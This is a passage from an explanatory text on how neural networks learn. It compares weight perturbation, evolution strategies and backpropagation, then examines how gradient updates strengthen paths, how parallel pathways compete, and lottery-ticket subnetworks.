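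This method needs one extra forward pass for each weight. That is practical for two weights, but a model with a billion weights would need a billion extra passes for a single update. Backpropagation computes all the gradients in one backward pass, which takes only a few times as much computation as a forward pass.

Minsky described the experimental method as a way to improve a black box, a machine whose settings one can adjust and whose score one can read, but for which one has no mathematical description to differentiate. The program that trains a neural network has the value of every weight and the function of every unit, so the network is not a black box to it. Backpropagation uses this information to calculate in advance what a small change to each weight would do.

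Minsky also mentioned a variant in which every setting jitters at once and the machine correlates each setting's jitter with the change in the score. Researchers now call this *weight perturbation* when they apply it to a network. After each random nudge to all the weights, the update is:

change in weight = −step size × (loss with the nudges − loss without) × nudge to that weight ÷ variance of the nudges

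Every weight moves in the direction of its nudge if the nudges lower the loss, and in the opposite direction if they raise it. The table shows all the possibilities for the two-weight network when a coin toss decides whether each nudge is +0.01 or −0.01. Each gradient estimate is the change in loss divided by the weight's nudge, slightly rounded.

| Nudge to *w1* | Nudge to *w2* | Change in loss | Estimate for *w1* | Estimate for *w2* |
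|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.03 | 3 | 3 |
| +0.01 | −0.01 | +0.05 | 5 | −5 |
| −0.01 | +0.01 | −0.05 | 5 | −5 |
| −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.03 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | | | 4 | −1 |

The average of the estimates is the true gradient, but no single trial gives it. In half the trials, the estimate for *w2* has the wrong sign. Both weights share one score, and *w1* affects it more, so *w2* gets credit or blame for what *w1* did. An estimate is unbiased when it is right on average. Weight perturbation is only nearly unbiased, because nudges of a finite size can leave a small error when the loss curves.

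*Node perturbation* adds the random nudges to the units instead of the weights. If a nudge of 0.01 to the hidden unit raises the loss by 0.04, the unit's estimated error signal is 4, and multiplying it by the input of 1 gives the gradient for *w1*. A network has far fewer units than weights, so this method has fewer effects on the loss to separate.

A third method, the *forward gradient*, uses a single forward pass to calculate the exact rate at which the loss changes along a random direction in the space of weights. For a direction that raises both weights equally, the rate is 4 − 1 = 3, so the estimate is (3, 3), as in the first row of the table. Because the rate is exact, the estimate is unbiased and avoids the small error from finite nudges. The estimate is still noisy, because a single direction can't separate the effects of the two weights.

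### How learning slows as networks grow

With more weights, each one's effect is harder to find in the shared score. Werfel, Xie and Seung, in *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks*, worked out how much this slows learning in a case simple enough to solve exactly. Their network has *N* inputs connected directly to *M* outputs, and it learns to imitate another network of the same shape. At the best step size for each method, the fraction of the error that disappears with each example is approximately:

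- 1/*N* for the exact gradient
- 1/(*M* × *N*) for node perturbation
- 1/(*M* × *N*²) for weight perturbation

Node perturbation is therefore slower than the exact gradient by a factor of the number of outputs, and weight perturbation is slower than node perturbation by a factor of the number of inputs. One simulation used a network with 20 inputs and 25 outputs. According to the formulas, halving its error takes about 14 examples with the exact gradient, about 350 with node perturbation and about 6,900 with weight perturbation.

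A random change to 500 weights is mostly irrelevant to the task, because only one component of it lies along the gradient. The rest is noise, typically √500, or about 22, times as large as the useful part, and averaging it away takes about 500 samples. Changing one weight at a time allows larger steps but doesn't avoid the problem, because there are 500 weights to go through.

Werfel and colleagues also found that the slowdown disappears if all three methods use the same very small step size. They then learn at the same rate until random noise sets a floor on the error, because a tiny movement at right angles to the gradient hardly changes the loss. However, the exact-gradient method could have used much larger steps. Werfel and colleagues also note that their calculation is a worst case, in which every direction in the space of weights matters equally. Perturbation does better if only a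 few directions matter.

*Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST* (Inoue, 2026) compares the two methods in a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, trained on a standard set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Weight perturbation eventually reached an accuracy of about 97 per cent on new images, close to the 97.5 to 98 per cent that backpropagation reached early in its training. This took up to 450,000 updates of 4,000 images each, or 30,000 passes through the training set. After ten passes, weight perturbation had reached 90.2 per cent and backpropagation 97.4 per cent. Weight perturbation therefore needed thousands of times as many passes through the data to get near the same accuracy.

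Deeper networks did worse. One with five hidden layers reached 73.1 per cent accuracy after ten passes. In longer training with 4,000 images per update, its accuracy improved for a while and then collapsed. Inoue found that smaller steps, or averaging over several random nudges, made deep networks more stable, but they still didn't match backpropagation. The experiments come from his 2023 master's thesis, and he estimated the final gap by eye from the plotted curves, so the last half a percentage point means little. They do show that the low accuracies in shorter runs were not the limit. For the small network, trial and error on the weights can find a solution nearly as good as backpropagation's, and its main drawback is the time it takes.

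### Evolution strategies on language models

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models with up to eight billion weights using a version of weight perturbation called *evolution strategies*. The evidence above suggests that weight perturbation should be hopeless at that scale. One round of training works as follows.

1. The program makes 30 altered versions of the model by adding a little random noise to every weight.
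2. Each version answers the same questions, always choosing its most probable next word. Differences in score therefore come from the altered weights and not from luck in the choice of words.
3. The program subtracts the average score from each score and divides by the spread of the scores.
4. It multiplies each version's noise by the resulting number, averages the 30 products and moves the original model a small step in that direction.

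There is no backward pass. The method is trial and error in the plainest sense, with whole networks as the things it tries.

The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. Qiu and colleagues compared evolution strategies with PPO and with GRPO, another policy gradient method, which compares each answer with other answers to the same question. All the methods used the same number of training evaluations. A Qwen model with seven billion weights solved 31.2 per cent of the puzzles before fine-tuning, 55.1 per cent after PPO, at most 54.2 per cent after GRPO and 66.8 per cent after evolution strategies. The smallest Qwen model, with half a billion weights, hardly improved under either policy gradient method but went from 0.1 to 14.4 per cent under evolution strategies. Across seven models, evolution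 strategies raised the score by an average of 36.4 percentage points, PPO by 17.9 and GRPO by about 21.

Earlier work had used 10,000 or more altered copies per round for networks with at most a few million weights. Qiu and colleagues could only guess why 30 were enough. They suggested that fine-tuning a pretrained model may depend on only a few directions in weight space, the favourable case that Werfel and colleagues had allowed for.

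In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a seven-billion-weight model on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown for 500 rounds each. Early in training, some of the 30 altered versions scored better than the original. Later, all 30 were usually worse, yet the original kept improving.

Their explanation starts with how the reward changes around a partly trained model. A random change to all the weights damages the model, and a larger change damages it more. In a space with billions of dimensions, these random changes all have almost the same length, so they do roughly the same general damage. The remaining differences between the versions depend largely on how far each change moved the weights in a useful direction. Suppose the original scores 50 and three altered versions score 41, 40 and 39. Subtracting the average of the three, which again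 acts as a baseline, leaves +1, 0 and −1 and removes the general damage from the comparison. The method then treats the best version as a success, even though it scored lower than the original.

The step that the model finally takes is much shorter than the changes that damaged the versions. Dailey and colleagues calculate that, for a smooth slope without measurement noise, averaging *N* versions of a model with *d* weights gives:

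irrelevant movement ÷ useful movement = √((*d* − 1) ÷ *N*)

For seven billion weights and 30 versions, the ratio is about 15,000, so the update is a very poor estimate of the gradient. But with the step sizes in these experiments, the update is only about an eleventh as long as the noise in a single version. If damage grows with the square of the distance, as in their model, the update does less than a hundredth of the damage that noise does, and it keeps the useful part. Without the averaging, the useful part would be much harder to separate from the damage. When Dailey and colleagues followed only the best of the 30 versions, scaled down to the size of a normal update, the model improved more slowly.

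They observed the same paradox in a network of 60,000 weights that started from random values, so it doesn't depend on pretraining. Pretraining does seem to reduce the number of trials needed, because a pretrained model can already do much of the task. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that, on school mathematics problems, a model with half a billion weights got worse late in training with 8 or 16 versions per round and needed at least 32 to improve steadily. For models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion weights, 16 versions did nearly as well as 64. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) improved already capable models with only two versions per round, provided they didn't divide the scores by their spread. With two versions, this division turns any difference into +1 and −1, so a lead of one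 question counts as much as a lead of a hundred.

Training from scratch appears harder. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) describes pretraining a small language model with evolution strategies, which required very large populations. Nobody has yet used the method to pretrain a model as large as those routinely trained with backpropagation.

The 15,000 units of irrelevant movement may also do harm. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that evolution strategies roughly matched GRPO on the task being trained, but that the model got steadily worse at the one earlier skill that was tested. Its weights had moved about 1,000 times further than under GRPO. *Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that a difference in reward between altered versions doesn't show that the method has found a direction near the best one, and that repeated movement in unrelated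 directions can make training unstable. It proposes searching only among combinations of directions already known to reduce the loss. It is therefore not settled whether evolution strategies have the large advantage over reinforcement learning that Qiu and colleagues reported. Their basic finding is better supported, since several groups have now improved large pretrained models with few trials per round.

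### Why early researchers missed backpropagation

Backpropagation is based on the chain rule of calculus, which dates from the seventeenth century. Control theorists in the 1950s used a closely related method to plan the path of a system over time. Yet Rosenblatt, Widrow and Hoff never found a satisfactory way to train more than one layer of weights. Rosenblatt usually wired the first layer at random and trained only the second, while Widrow and Hoff trained the first layer and fixed the second in advance.

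An important obstacle was the kind of unit early networks used. Biologists thought a nerve cell either fires or doesn't, and early networks copied this with units that output 1 if their total exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose the hidden unit in the two-weight example works this way, with a threshold of zero. When *w1* is 0.5, the total is 0.5 and the unit outputs 1. Raising *w1* to 0.51 leaves the output at 1, so the loss doesn't change and the gradient is zero. The output changes only when the total crosses the threshold, where it jumps and has no slope. Since the backward pass multiplies by the slope of each unit, a layer of such units passes back only zeros.

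Making small changes to such a network is no more informative. On many hard problems, a small change to a setting makes either no difference to the score or a very large one. Minsky called this the "mesa phenomenon" in 1961, after the flat-topped hills called mesas. A learner taking small steps where the score is flat learns nothing from them.

Widrow and Hoff avoided the problem in their single-layer network by measuring the error on the total before the threshold, which varies smoothly with the weights. This doesn't help a hidden layer, because nobody has specified what its totals should be. Widrow later said in an interview that he and Hoff would have loved to have something like backpropagation, but that it couldn't have worked with their units, which had a sharp threshold.

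A smooth unit avoids this problem. Rumelhart and colleagues used an S-shaped function and noted that any function with a bounded slope would work. The function common today turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its slope is 1 for every positive total, so the error signal can pass through whenever the unit is active.

Several people had the idea before it caught on. Seppo Linnainmaa described the general algorithm in a Finnish master's thesis in 1970, and Paul Werbos developed it for networks in the early 1970s but struggled to publish it. Rumelhart arrived at it independently in 1982, and the 1986 paper credits David Parker and Yann Le Cun with discovering it independently too. Hinton at first objected that units starting out alike would stay alike, and that training would get stuck in a *local minimum*, a state that isn't the best but that every small change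 makes worse. Random starting weights solve the first problem. On the second, the 1986 paper reports that networks rarely got stuck in a bad local minimum, and that adding a few connections usually provided a way around it.

Training still includes all-or-none steps. When a language model writes an answer, it picks one word or another, and the program that marks the answer returns right or wrong. Neither step has a usable slope, so the error signal can't pass back through it. The policy gradient therefore relies on trial and error, comparing sampled answers, and backpropagation carries the resulting signal from the word probabilities back through the network.

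### Credit assignment in the brain

Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that their procedure was "not a plausible model of learning in brains". The main objection concerns the backward pass, because computing the gradient for *w1* in the two-weight network required the value of *w2*. A synapse normally carries signals in one direction, so a brain would need a separate set of connections to carry errors back, with strengths that matched the forward ones. Researchers call this the *weight transport problem*. Werfel and colleagues add that each cell would have to distinguish error signals from ordinary ones and treat them differently.

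At the opposite extreme, a single reward signal reaches every synapse alike, as the button did in SNARC. Each synapse changes according to its own recent activity and a global signal such as dopamine. *Diffusing Blame* cites models that solve simple decision tasks this way, and one in which dopamine also bridges the delay between an action and its reward. But it notes that nobody had demonstrated these rules in deep networks on the standard tests of continuous movement. Weight perturbation is another candidate, because real synapses fluctuate spontaneously and each would need only its own fluctuation and the shared signal. Inoue leaves open whether an animal could ever get as much practice as his network needed.

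Between these extremes, some proposals give each cell its own teaching signal without an exact copy of the forward connections. Many rely on the shape of the main excitatory cells in the cortex, which receive sensory input on *dendrites* (branches that collect signals) near the cell body and feedback from other areas on dendrites further away. *Local processors*, a review of research on dendrites, describes how the mismatch between these inputs could serve as a local error and drive changes at nearby synapses. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* presents a similar computer model, in which each cell's error is the difference between excitation from above and inhibition from neighbouring cells. The model uses these errors to adjust synapses across several layers. This shows that such a mechanism could work under strict biological constraints,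 but not that animals use it.

None of these rules has replaced backpropagation in engineering. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey of learning rules, concludes that each alternative usually gives up some accuracy, depth, generality or ability to scale, and that none matches backpropagation on all three of scale, generality and fit with existing hardware. This is only weak evidence against them as theories of the brain, because the brain runs on different hardware and may not need to match a data centre.

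More direct evidence has to come from animals. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, trained mice to control the activity of two small groups of cells in the cortex, each of four or five. The two groups were intermingled, and the experimenters decided how their activity would earn a reward. They therefore knew which cells mattered to the outcome, which is almost never possible with natural behaviour. A global reward signal should be the same in neighbouring cells, whereas a teaching signal tailored to each cell should differ according to the cell's role. Francioni and colleagues report tailored signals in the dendrites. This is evidence against a theory in which learning depends only on a single global reward signal. It isn't evidence for backpropagation in particular, because several of the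 proposed rules also send each cell its own signal.

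## Whether success strengthens the internal paths that were active

In the popular account, whole paths that led to a success grow stronger. Backpropagation computes a separate gradient for each weight, but a path is a chain of weights, so the gradients show how the path changes. The result is simplest in a network of *rectified linear units* (ReLUs), a common type of unit that turns negative totals into zero.

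### The output as a sum over paths

A path starts at one input, passes through one unit in each hidden layer, and ends at the output. *Disentangling deep neural networks with rectified linear units using duality* (2021) assigns each path two numbers. The *value* of a path is the product of all the weights along it, so it is the same for every input. Its *activity* for a given input is 1 if every hidden unit on the path is active, and 0 otherwise.

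Many networks also add a constant, called a bias, to each unit's total. Without biases, the output is:

output = sum over active paths of (input at the start of the path × value of the path)

The formula is exact because, for a given input, each unit either passes its total on or outputs zero. Removing the units that output zero leaves a network that only multiplies and adds, and expanding its arithmetic gives one term per path. A different input may activate different units and therefore different paths. Biases add further terms. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) shows that a bias in the first hidden layer is multiplied by the weights that follow it along a path, just as an input is. Language models also contain operations that multiply activations by one another, so the formula doesn't describe them exactly.

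A network has far more paths than weights. One with 100 inputs, three hidden layers of 100 units and one output has 30,100 weights and 100 million paths. Each of those weights belongs to at least 10,000 paths, so training cannot strengthen one path without affecting others.

If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is also a sum over paths:

gradient for a weight = (output − correct output) × sum over active paths through it of (input × product of the other weights on the path)

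The two-weight chain in the previous section has only one path, and the formula gives −2 × 1 × (−2) = 4 for *w1*, as before. Backpropagation computes these sums without listing the paths.

### What one update does to an active path

Suppose an input of 1 feeds three hidden units, and each of them feeds the output. Path A has weights of 1 and 1.5, path B has weights of 1 and −0.6, and path C has weights of −0.5 and 2. The hidden unit on path C receives −0.5, so it outputs 0. The network's output is therefore 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9. The table shows each path's contribution after one supervised update with a step size of 0.1, for four possible correct outputs.

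| Correct output | Path A (was 1.5) | Path B (was −0.6) | Path C (was 0) | New output (was 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.5 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1.533 | −0.586 | 0 | 0.946 |
| 0.8 | 1.468 | −0.614 | 0 | 0.854 |
| 3 | 2.249 | −0.341 | 0 | 1.908 |

When the network outputs 0.9 and the correct output is also 0.9, its weights don't change. The law of effect predicts the most strengthening in this case, because a perfect answer should bring the most satisfaction. An operator who pressed SNARC's button after every good result would have kept strengthening the active units however well the machine was doing.

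If the correct output is 1, the network's output of 0.9 is slightly too low. Paths A and B were both active, but the update strengthens only A, which raised the output, and weakens B, which lowered it. If the correct output is 0.8, the same output is slightly too high, so the update weakens A and strengthens B. The error is the same size in both cases but in opposite directions, and a score alone doesn't show the direction.

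In this kind of training, a path can grow most after a failure. Path A grows most when the answer is worst, gaining about 23 times as much when the correct output is 3 as when it is 1.

The popular account is right that neither weight on path C changes. SNARC's motor likewise did not turn the knob of a unit that had not fired. Here, though, the weights stay the same because a small change to either would leave the unit inactive and the output unchanged. If another input activated the unit, its weights could start to change. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) describes a larger version of this case. Its network divides each layer into groups of units, called modules, and uses only one module per layer for each input. Classification errors then change only the selected module. The method adds a second loss so that training can also change which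 module is selected. This loss is based on the activity of all the modules before the selection.

A path that makes the answer worse can still get stronger if it shares a weight with other paths. Suppose the input first passes through a weight of 1 to a single unit, which then feeds both A and B. Let A's last weight be 4 instead of 1.5, so that the output is 3.4, and let the correct output be 3.5. Path B again makes the error larger. With a step size of 0.02, the changes to B's own two weights would by themselves weaken it, moving its value from −0.6 to about −0.597. But the shared weight rises, because strengthening A reduces the error more than strengthening B increases it. As a result, B's value ends up at about −0.601, slightly stronger than before.

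An update usually adds up the gradients from many examples, so a weight can decrease even though a higher value would have helped on one of them. *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) describes each path as having its own effective dataset, because a path learns only from the examples on which it is active.

### Competition between two paths

The popular account is more accurate when two paths could do the same job. Suppose two parallel paths start with values of 0.01 and 0.0001. The input and the correct output are always 1, so the two values have to add up to 1. Either path could supply the full value, or the two could split it in any proportion.

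If each path is a single weight, both weights have the same gradient. Every update adds the same amount to each:

change in each weight = step size × remaining error

Here the remaining error is the correct output minus the actual output. The difference between the strengths of the two paths stays at 0.0099 throughout training. When the strengths add up to 1, they are about 0.505 and 0.495. The first path started out 100 times as strong as the second but is now only about 2% stronger.

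Now suppose each path consists of two equal weights in series. The strong path has two weights of 0.1 and the weak path has two weights of 0.01. The gradient for a weight now includes the other weight on its path, which has the same size:

change in a weight = step size × remaining error × that weight

Each update multiplies all four weights by the same factor, so the strong path remains 100 times as strong as the weak one. When the two paths' values add up to 1, the strong path's value is 100/101, or about 0.99, and the weak path's is 1/101, or about 0.01.

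Training preserves the ratio between the two paths' values when each path has two weights, but increases it when each has three or more. If a path has three equal weights, each weight grows at a rate proportional to its own square. For very small steps, this means that 1 divided by the weight falls at the same speed on both paths. This quantity starts at 4.64 on the strong path and 21.54 on the weak one, and the difference stays at about 16.9. At the end of training, the quantity is about 1 on the strong path and therefore about 17.9 on the weak one, so the weak path's value is about 1/17.9³, or less than 0.0002.

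The next table gives the final values for longer paths, assuming very small steps. In the last column, the two paths start almost equal, at 0.0011 and 0.001.

| Weights in each path | Starting at 0.01 and 0.0001 | Starting at 0.0011 and 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.505 and 0.495 | 0.500 and 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.990 and 0.010 | 0.524 and 0.476 |
| 3 | 0.9998 and 0.0002 | 0.674 and 0.326 |
| 7 | 0.9999 and 0.0001 | 0.961 and 0.039 |

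The paths grow only while the network's answers are wrong. A path that is already strong pulls further ahead each time the network uses it, which looks much like a habit taking hold. But as the strong path approaches the correct output, the error disappears and both paths stop growing, although the weak one has hardly started. Blocking in animals works the same way. An animal learns almost nothing about a light when a tone already predicts the food.

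*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) provided the mathematics for networks of this kind, in which units pass their totals on unchanged. It showed that they often improve little for long periods before their error drops suddenly. This happens in the two-weight example because the value of a path grows at a rate proportional to its current value times the remaining error. The value is tiny at the start and the error is tiny at the end, so most of the progress comes in between.

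### When one path takes over

Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice (2022), in *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways*, studied the same competition between larger pathways, each with 1,000 units per hidden layer. Their network learned which properties belonged to which of eight items. With two layers of weights, the two pathways shared each feature of the task roughly equally. This agrees with the two-weight example, because wide pathways with random weights start out almost equally strong. With seven layers, each of the strongest features was mostly in one pathway, which depended on the random starting weights. ReLU networks showed the same trend.

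Shi and colleagues point to AlexNet, an early network for recognising images, as a possible example from practice. It had two parallel pathways because its makers had split it between two processors. One pathway learned mainly about colour and the other mainly about texture.

An early disadvantage can therefore last. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports that when one of two pathways has a temporary deficit early in training, the other ends up learning more of the feature. The effect is larger in deeper networks. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (2025) finds that the starting weights alone can produce a similar result, because the faster pathway can account for all the data before the slower one has begun to grow.

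Competition can also arise when a network selects which of its parts to use. In a *mixture of experts*, a router sends each input to one or more of several subnetworks, called experts. *Routing in Gradient Space* (2026) analyses an idealised version in which an expert learns faster the more inputs it receives, and the router favours experts with a low loss. A tiny early lead can then grow until one expert receives every input. This feedback comes closer to the popular account, because an expert that does well is used more and so learns more.

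However, a single path does not always win. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, found that winner-takes-all results depend on small steps. They explain this with *sharpness*, a measure of how steeply the loss curves around a solution. Training can settle at a solution only if the step size is below 2 divided by the sharpness, because with larger steps it keeps overshooting.

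Suppose two paths of 20 layers have to produce a total value of 1. If one path produces all of it, the sharpness is 20 and the step size has to be below 0.1 for training to settle. If each path produces half, the sharpness is about 10.7 and the limit rises to about 0.19. With a step size between these limits, one path first takes over, as it would with small steps. The output then begins to swing above and below the correct value, which gradually shifts value to the other path until training can settle. Kim and Lee observed the same rebalancing in a small network with curved activation functions. The rebalancing requires more than two layers per path, because with two the sharpness is the same however the value is divided. Larger steps would therefore not shift value to the weak path in the two-weight example.

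### The neural race

Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, asked which pathways come to dominate when a network learns many tasks. They used *gated deep linear networks*, where each unit passes on the weighted sum of its inputs unchanged, but gates can switch units or connections off. They set the gates for each input in advance, and training changes only the weights. With the gates fixed, the gradient for each set of connections is a sum over the paths through it, and in some cases the equations can be solved for the whole course of training.

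One of their networks had seven banks of input units, seven banks of output units and two hidden layers between them. An item could arrive at any input bank, and the network had to produce its description at a particular output bank. Gates switched on the relevant input and output banks, while the hidden layers were always on. There were 49 possible routes, but each input bank was trained with only four output banks, which left 21 routes untrained. After training, the network also produced the right descriptions on those 21 routes.

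It succeeded because a given item produced the same hidden activity whichever input bank received it. Each output bank had learned to decode this activity, so an untrained route only combined two halves already trained in other routes.

The network could also have made no errors in training by using a separate pathway for each route, but it would then have had nothing to use on the untrained routes. Success on the training tasks therefore can't explain why the network learned a shared pathway instead. Saxe and colleagues explain that a shared pathway learns faster because its weights receive gradients from every route that uses them, while weights on a dedicated pathway receive gradients from only one.

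Suppose a network has ten input banks and ten output banks, and all 100 routes between them train. According to their equations, if the weights are equally strong, the hidden weights of a fully shared pathway learn 100 times as fast as those of a dedicated pathway, and the input and output weights learn ten times as fast. When both kinds of pathway exist in one network, the shared one reduces the error first and leaves the others little to learn. This is closer to Thorndike's law of exercise than to his law of effect, because the pathway used most often learns the most, although use strengthens a pathway only while there is error left to remove.

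The shared solution's advantage depends on how many routes are trained. In the simulations, it reliably dominated once about 40 per cent of the routes were in the training data. Saxe and colleagues then tested networks on rotated images, with 10,000 tasks based on handwritten digits and 1,600 based on small photographs. Performance on untrained tasks also became nearly perfect at around 40 per cent.

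Large random starting weights remove both the race and the generalisation. The hidden units already respond in enough different ways for small adjustments to bring the error on the training tasks to zero. But items from different input banks keep their own random patterns of hidden activity, and the network fails on the routes it has not trained on.

The result also depends on the update rule. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, repeated the routing task with a simplified version of Muon, an update rule used for some large language models, including DeepSeek-V4. Ordinary gradient descent changes the weights most in the directions where the gradient is strongest, while Muon aims to change them equally in every direction the gradient contains. Both methods solved the training routes perfectly, but only gradient descent found the shared solution. The simplified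 Muon learned each route separately and failed on new ones. Gradient descent succeeded after training on only 14 of the 49 routes (29 per cent), so the 40 per cent figure is not a general threshold.

Ordinary networks have no experimenter to set their gates, so Jarvis and colleagues treated each ReLU as a gate that opens when its total input is positive. They trained a ReLU network on four examples that had a simple solution, using one informative input, and a more complicated one, using a combination of two others. They also built a gated network for each solution. The ReLU network followed whichever gated network learned faster. When the informative input was weak, it adopted the complicated solution even though the simple one would still have worked.

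In a second task, Jarvis and colleagues found that a path can persist while producing errors. The network had to list objects' properties, some of which applied in only one of three contexts. Its behaviour matched that of a gated network with four pathways. Three of these were each active in two contexts but produced labels belonging to all three. The other pathways learned to cancel the wrong labels, so the answer was right only when the pathways' outputs were combined. The popular account, in which success selects the good paths, does not allow for a path whose errors remain because others correct them.

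### Path lengths in residual networks

An early explanation of very deep networks also used the idea of many paths through one network. In an ordinary deep network, the gradient can shrink as it passes back through the layers, leaving the early layers little to learn from. *Residual networks* reduce this problem by adding the input of each module, a small group of layers, to its output. A signal can then go through a module or skip it, so a network with *n* modules has 2ⁿ paths from input to output, counting by modules rather than individual units.

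*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) measured which of these routes carry the gradient. The main network had 110 layers in 54 modules and classified small photographs. More than 95 per cent of its routes passed through 19 to 35 modules. But the gradient along a route shrank exponentially with the number of modules, and almost all of the total gradient came from routes of 5 to 17 modules, which made up only 0.45 per cent of all routes.

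One experiment tested whether training needed long routes by using only a random 23 of a new network's 54 modules for each batch of images. Its routes were then about as long as those that had carried the gradient. The network's error rate was 5.96 per cent, compared with 6.10 per cent for the full network. The difference was not statistically significant, so long routes were unnecessary during training. Removing almost any one module from a trained network also made little difference, whereas removing any layer from an ordinary 15-layer network reduced its accuracy to chance.

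These results fit the idea that most of the learning happens along a few paths, but those paths differed from the rest in their length, not in their past success. The measurement is also approximate, because Veit and colleagues multiplied the average size of the gradient along a path of a given length by the number of paths of that length, although gradients that point in different directions partly cancel.

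Later work on paths considered more than the size of the gradient. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) examines how far the gradients for different inputs agree. In a network with random weights, the products of the weights along different paths are uncorrelated, so two inputs produce similar gradients only to the extent that they activate the same paths. Kim and Lee found that short paths grow faster at first in their simplified networks. But with large steps, longer paths later took over part of the computation, so the paths that learn most early in training need not dominate at the end.

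### Strengthening after a reward

In reinforcement learning, a success can strengthen some, but not all, of the paths behind an answer. Suppose the 0.9 in the first example is the score that a model gives to an answer that it then produces. If the reward is above the baseline, the policy gradient raises the score, so path A grows and path B shrinks. If the reward is below the baseline, the opposite happens.

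The law of effect thus holds for the answer, which becomes more likely after a success, but not for every path that was active. Path B was making the answer less likely, so the success weakens it. Paths that raised the scores of rival answers also weaken, because the update lowers those scores.

In pretraining, paths are not strengthened because the model succeeded. A path that favours the word in the text is strengthened more after a poor prediction than after a good one, because an unlikely word brings a larger correction. Even an excellent prediction leads to some change, but these changes can cancel over many examples. If "mat" is the next word in three quarters of otherwise identical cases and the model gives it a probability of 0.75, the increases and decreases in the score for "mat" balance.

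"Strengthened" therefore has a narrower meaning than in the popular account. Apart from the side effects of shared weights, an active path grows stronger when a larger contribution from it would reduce the loss, and usually faster if it is already strong. In supervised training this happens whether or not the answer was a success, and a path that helped produce a perfect answer gets no update from that example.

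## Whether training selects structures that were already there

According to the popular account, learning strengthens something that already exists. Training would then be *selection*, or choosing among existing variants, as a shopper does when she tries on twenty coats and buys one. The alternative is *construction*, or building something that did not exist, as a tailor does when he makes a coat to measure.

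One can examine a network before training to tell whether training selects existing structures or constructs new ones. If training selects, some part of the untrained network should already perform the task, or come close, and the trained network should keep using that part. An observer should also be able to find that part without training the network first. If training constructs, the useful structure should appear only as the weights change.

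Finding the subnetwork in advance matters because a network contains so many subnetworks that a good one may exist simply because of their number. A subnetwork can include or omit each connection, so a network with 1,000 connections contains 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible subnetworks, a number with 302 digits. Similarly, a list of every possible string of 500 letters contains every very short English poem, including those nobody has written, but picking one out would take about as much skill as writing it.

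The argument for selection has two premises:

1. An untrained network contains subnetworks that are good at the task, or good at learning it.
2. Ordinary training works by finding them.

### Lottery tickets

Engineers can often remove more than 90 per cent of a trained network's weights without losing accuracy, a procedure called pruning. But the small networks that remained had proved hard to train from fresh random weights. Frankle and Carbin (2018) found in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that these small networks could train well from the right starting weights.

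1. Give a network random weights and keep a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove the weights that are smallest after training. The record of which weights stay and which go is the *mask*.
4. Return the remaining weights to their original random values and train the small network alone.

Repeating this, typically removing about a fifth of the remaining weights each time, produced the smallest successful networks. Frankle and Carbin called a small network that succeeded a *winning ticket* because its random starting weights were lucky. They hypothesized that a large network with random weights contains a much smaller subnetwork that, trained alone from those same weights, becomes at least as accurate as the full network in no more training steps.

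In a 266,000-weight network that classified handwritten digits, a ticket with 21 per cent of the weights reached its best point 38 per cent sooner than the full network, and one with only 3.6 per cent did about as well as the full network. When Frankle and Carbin kept a ticket's connections but gave them new random weights, it learned more slowly and less well, so the connections alone can't explain the ticket's success. At 21 per cent, the original ticket learned about two and a half times as fast as the versions with new weights and was half a percentage point more accurate.

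A winning ticket still has to be trained. The hypothesis is that part of the network starts in a good position to learn the task, which is weaker than claiming that the solution is already there.

### Networks that work without trained weights

Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, tested the stronger claim. They applied a mask from a trained network to the original random weights, without further training, and got nearly 40 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits, where guessing gives about 10. A mask that kept only weights that had ended up large without changing sign reached about 80 per cent. Replacing each remaining weight with a constant of the same sign raised this to 86 per cent. The same method reached 41 per cent on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

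Zhou and colleagues called these masks *supermasks*. They also trained the mask by gradient descent while leaving the random weights fixed. The table gives the best accuracy, in per cent, for each treatment.

| Weights and mask | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, mask from a trained network | 79.3 | 24.0 |
| Constants with the original signs, mask from a trained network | 86.3 | 41.0 |
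| Random weights, mask trained directly | 95.3 | 65.4 |
| Random weights, mask trained directly, remaining weights rescaled | 97.8 | 76.3 |
| Ordinary trained weights | 97.7 | 78.3 |

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, extended the result to ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. They found an untrained subnetwork inside a large random network that performed as well as a trained ResNet-34, a standard network, despite being smaller.

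They also explained why such subnetworks should exist. Suppose each subnetwork has a tiny probability *q* of being good enough, and there are *S* subnetworks. Then:

probability that none is good enough = (1 − *q*)^*S*

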